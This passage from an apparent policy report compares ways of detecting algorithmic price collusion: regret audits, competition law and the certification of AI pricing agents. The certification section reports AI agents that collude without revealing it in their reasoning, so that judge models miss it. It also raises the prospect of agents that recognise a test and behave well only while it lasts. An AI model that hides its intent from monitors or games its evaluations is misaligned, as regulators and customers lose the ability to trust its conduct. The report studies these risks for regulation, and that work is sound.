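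A more basic problem is that the auditor usually knows only a range for a seller's unit cost. The seller passes if any cost in that range would make its regret low. In the market with three prices, the true cost is 1.00, but if it were 1.29 or more, 1.92 would be the best reply to a rival charging 1.92. Two colluding sellers would therefore pass if the auditor's range included 1.30. Hartline and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations with Q-learning sellers, whose high prices passed when the range extended far enough above their true cost.

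This affects how the audit could fit into American law, which has two ways to judge a business practice. Under a *per se* rule, the practice is illegal whatever its effects. Under the *rule of reason*, a court weighs its purpose and effects in the particular market. Hartline and colleagues propose the audit as a per se rule but accept that the regulator may need the rule of reason to decide which costs are reasonable. They also list a possible per se rule that is much closer to the common-knowledge test, in which a regulator would write a formal specification that excludes collusion and require firms to prove that their algorithms meet it. That rule would check a given algorithm, though, not what a group of sellers is able to do.

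### High prices without threats

A pass shows that the seller responded to its rivals' prices almost as profitably as it could, for at least one plausible value of its own cost. It doesn't show whether the rivals did the same. In a market with two sellers, average prices must approach the competitive level if both have vanishing calibrated regret, but they need not if only one does.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows how much difference this makes. One seller first adopts a learning algorithm that is guaranteed to have low regret. A second seller then draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution and never reacts to the first, so it cannot make threats. Both can still earn far more than they would under competition.

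For example, suppose the product costs nothing to supply, customers pay at most 1, and the cheaper seller gets every sale. The second seller draws its price at random so that the chance of its being at least p is 1/(e × p), for p between 1/e (about 0.37) and 1. The learner then earns about p × 1/(e × p) = 1/e on average, whatever price p it charges in that range. A tiny change to the distribution makes prices near 1 slightly more profitable, so the learner settles there. The second seller then makes the sale whenever it draws a lower price, and also earns about 1/e on average. Customers pay about 2/e (0.74) on average, whereas competition would have brought the price down almost to zero.

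The learner passes the audit, but the second seller fails badly, because charging just under 1 in every round would have earned it almost 1. The second seller still has no reason to switch, since the learner would soon react. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that two such algorithms can be in equilibrium, meaning that neither seller can gain by replacing its own. This result counts against the common view among economists that collusion requires either threats or a seller that fails to maximise profit. It is a weaker objection to the audit, as long as every seller has to pass.

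A failed audit does not prove collusion either. The GPT-5-mini agents that charged 2.31 would fail, although they earned barely more than they would have under competition. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites Hartline's argument that some high prices are better understood as one seller's failure to compete than as collusion. Hartline, Long and Zhang still consider it fair to fail such sellers, because algorithms that pass are available to everyone.

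The audit's most contentious feature is that it holds rivals' prices fixed. A patient seller that stays at 1.92 because it expects retaliation is maximising its profit over time, but it fails the audit. Hartline, Long and Zhang accept this and regard algorithms that take rivals' reactions into account as a problem. European law expressly lets firms adapt to the conduct they expect from competitors, and American courts tolerate it too. Making the audit compulsory would therefore change what is legal, as well as how regulators detect violations.

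### Certifying agents before they set prices

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes testing the agents themselves. Firms would have to show that an AI agent behaves competitively before it makes market decisions. Otherwise, regulators would presume that a firm using the agent intends to collude.

An agent's written reasoning, which a court might want to use as evidence, may not show how collusive the agent is. In one experiment, researchers altered the internal signals of a small DeepSeek model to make it more or less collusive. Depending on the setting, two such agents captured from 1 to 78 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Another model read their reasoning and put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 percent at every setting. Seven different models used as judges also failed to track the change.

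This is good evidence that a firm could make an agent collude without leaving signs in its reasoning, but weaker evidence about agents that nobody has altered in this way. In the same paper, an explicit instruction to collude did change what the agents wrote.

The proposal sets out several principles for a certificate:

- The test markets must be secret and change often, so that developers can't train for them.
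- Examiners judge prices and profits, not the agent's reasoning.
- The agent faces copies of itself as well as known collusive and competitive partners.
- A certificate covers one fixed set of instructions, and any change to the instructions or the model voids it.

Profit alone would be a poor criterion. When the researchers told the DeepSeek agents to avoid collusion, the agents' share of the profit gap fell from 44 to 19 percent, but their average price rose from 1.67 to 1.90. Customers were worse off, so the proposal also requires prices near the competitive level.

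The paper considers the objection that tacit collusion is lawful for people, so machines should not face a stricter rule. It replies that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it hard to sustain and courts find it hard to prove, and that AI agents remove the first obstacle. This reply assumes that agents collude reliably, and the laboratory evidence for that may not carry over to real markets. The paper itself found that GPT-5.4 responded better than the small model to instructions not to collude.

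Other critics think that existing law can adapt, or that certification is premature and would burden firms while models are changing quickly. The RealPage settlements give some support to the view that existing law can adapt, but only for cases with shared data. Under Willow Bridge's settlement, if the company uses pricing software from a vendor other than RealPage, the vendor must certify that the product meets the limits on confidential data and pricing features. A vendor can check that by examining its product, but nobody can test an agent with every partner it might encounter.

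An agent might also recognise the test and price competitively only while it lasts. The paper compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran cleanly only during emissions tests. It suggests checking the model's internal signals for such recognition, because what the agent writes may not reveal it.

### The approaches side by side

| Approach | What it needs | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
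|---|---|---|---|
| Common-knowledge test | A model of the market and of what each agent observes | One joint plan works throughout the common-knowledge neighbourhood | Whether the agents would choose that plan or keep to it |
| Competition law | Evidence of conduct, such as messages, contracts, shared data and prices | The firms agreed | What to do about high prices without an agreement |
| Regret audit | One seller's prices and sales, and a range for its costs | The seller did or did not respond profitably to its rivals' prices | Why it priced as it did |
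| Certification | The agent and a set of simulated markets | How the agent priced in those markets | What it does with other partners, or when it recognises a test |

The four approaches give different results even in simple cases. The next table shows their results for two sellers in the three-price market, assuming that the auditor knows the sellers' costs and that the agents behave the same way during certification as they do in the market.

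| Case | Common-knowledge test | Competition law | Regret audit | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents stay at 1.92 without any contact between the firms | able to collude | probably lawful | fail | fail |
| Firms agree on 1.92, but both cheat at once and charge 1.47 | able to collude | illegal | pass | pass |
| Agents stay at 1.47 without any contact between the firms | able to collude | lawful | pass | pass |

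Results from one approach can still serve as evidence in another. A bidding record far above the three-in-four ceiling suggests that information passed between the bidders. If the auditor has the costs right, such a record tends to rule out independent action, so a court could treat it as a plus factor. High regret would be less useful in court, because incompetence alone can produce it.
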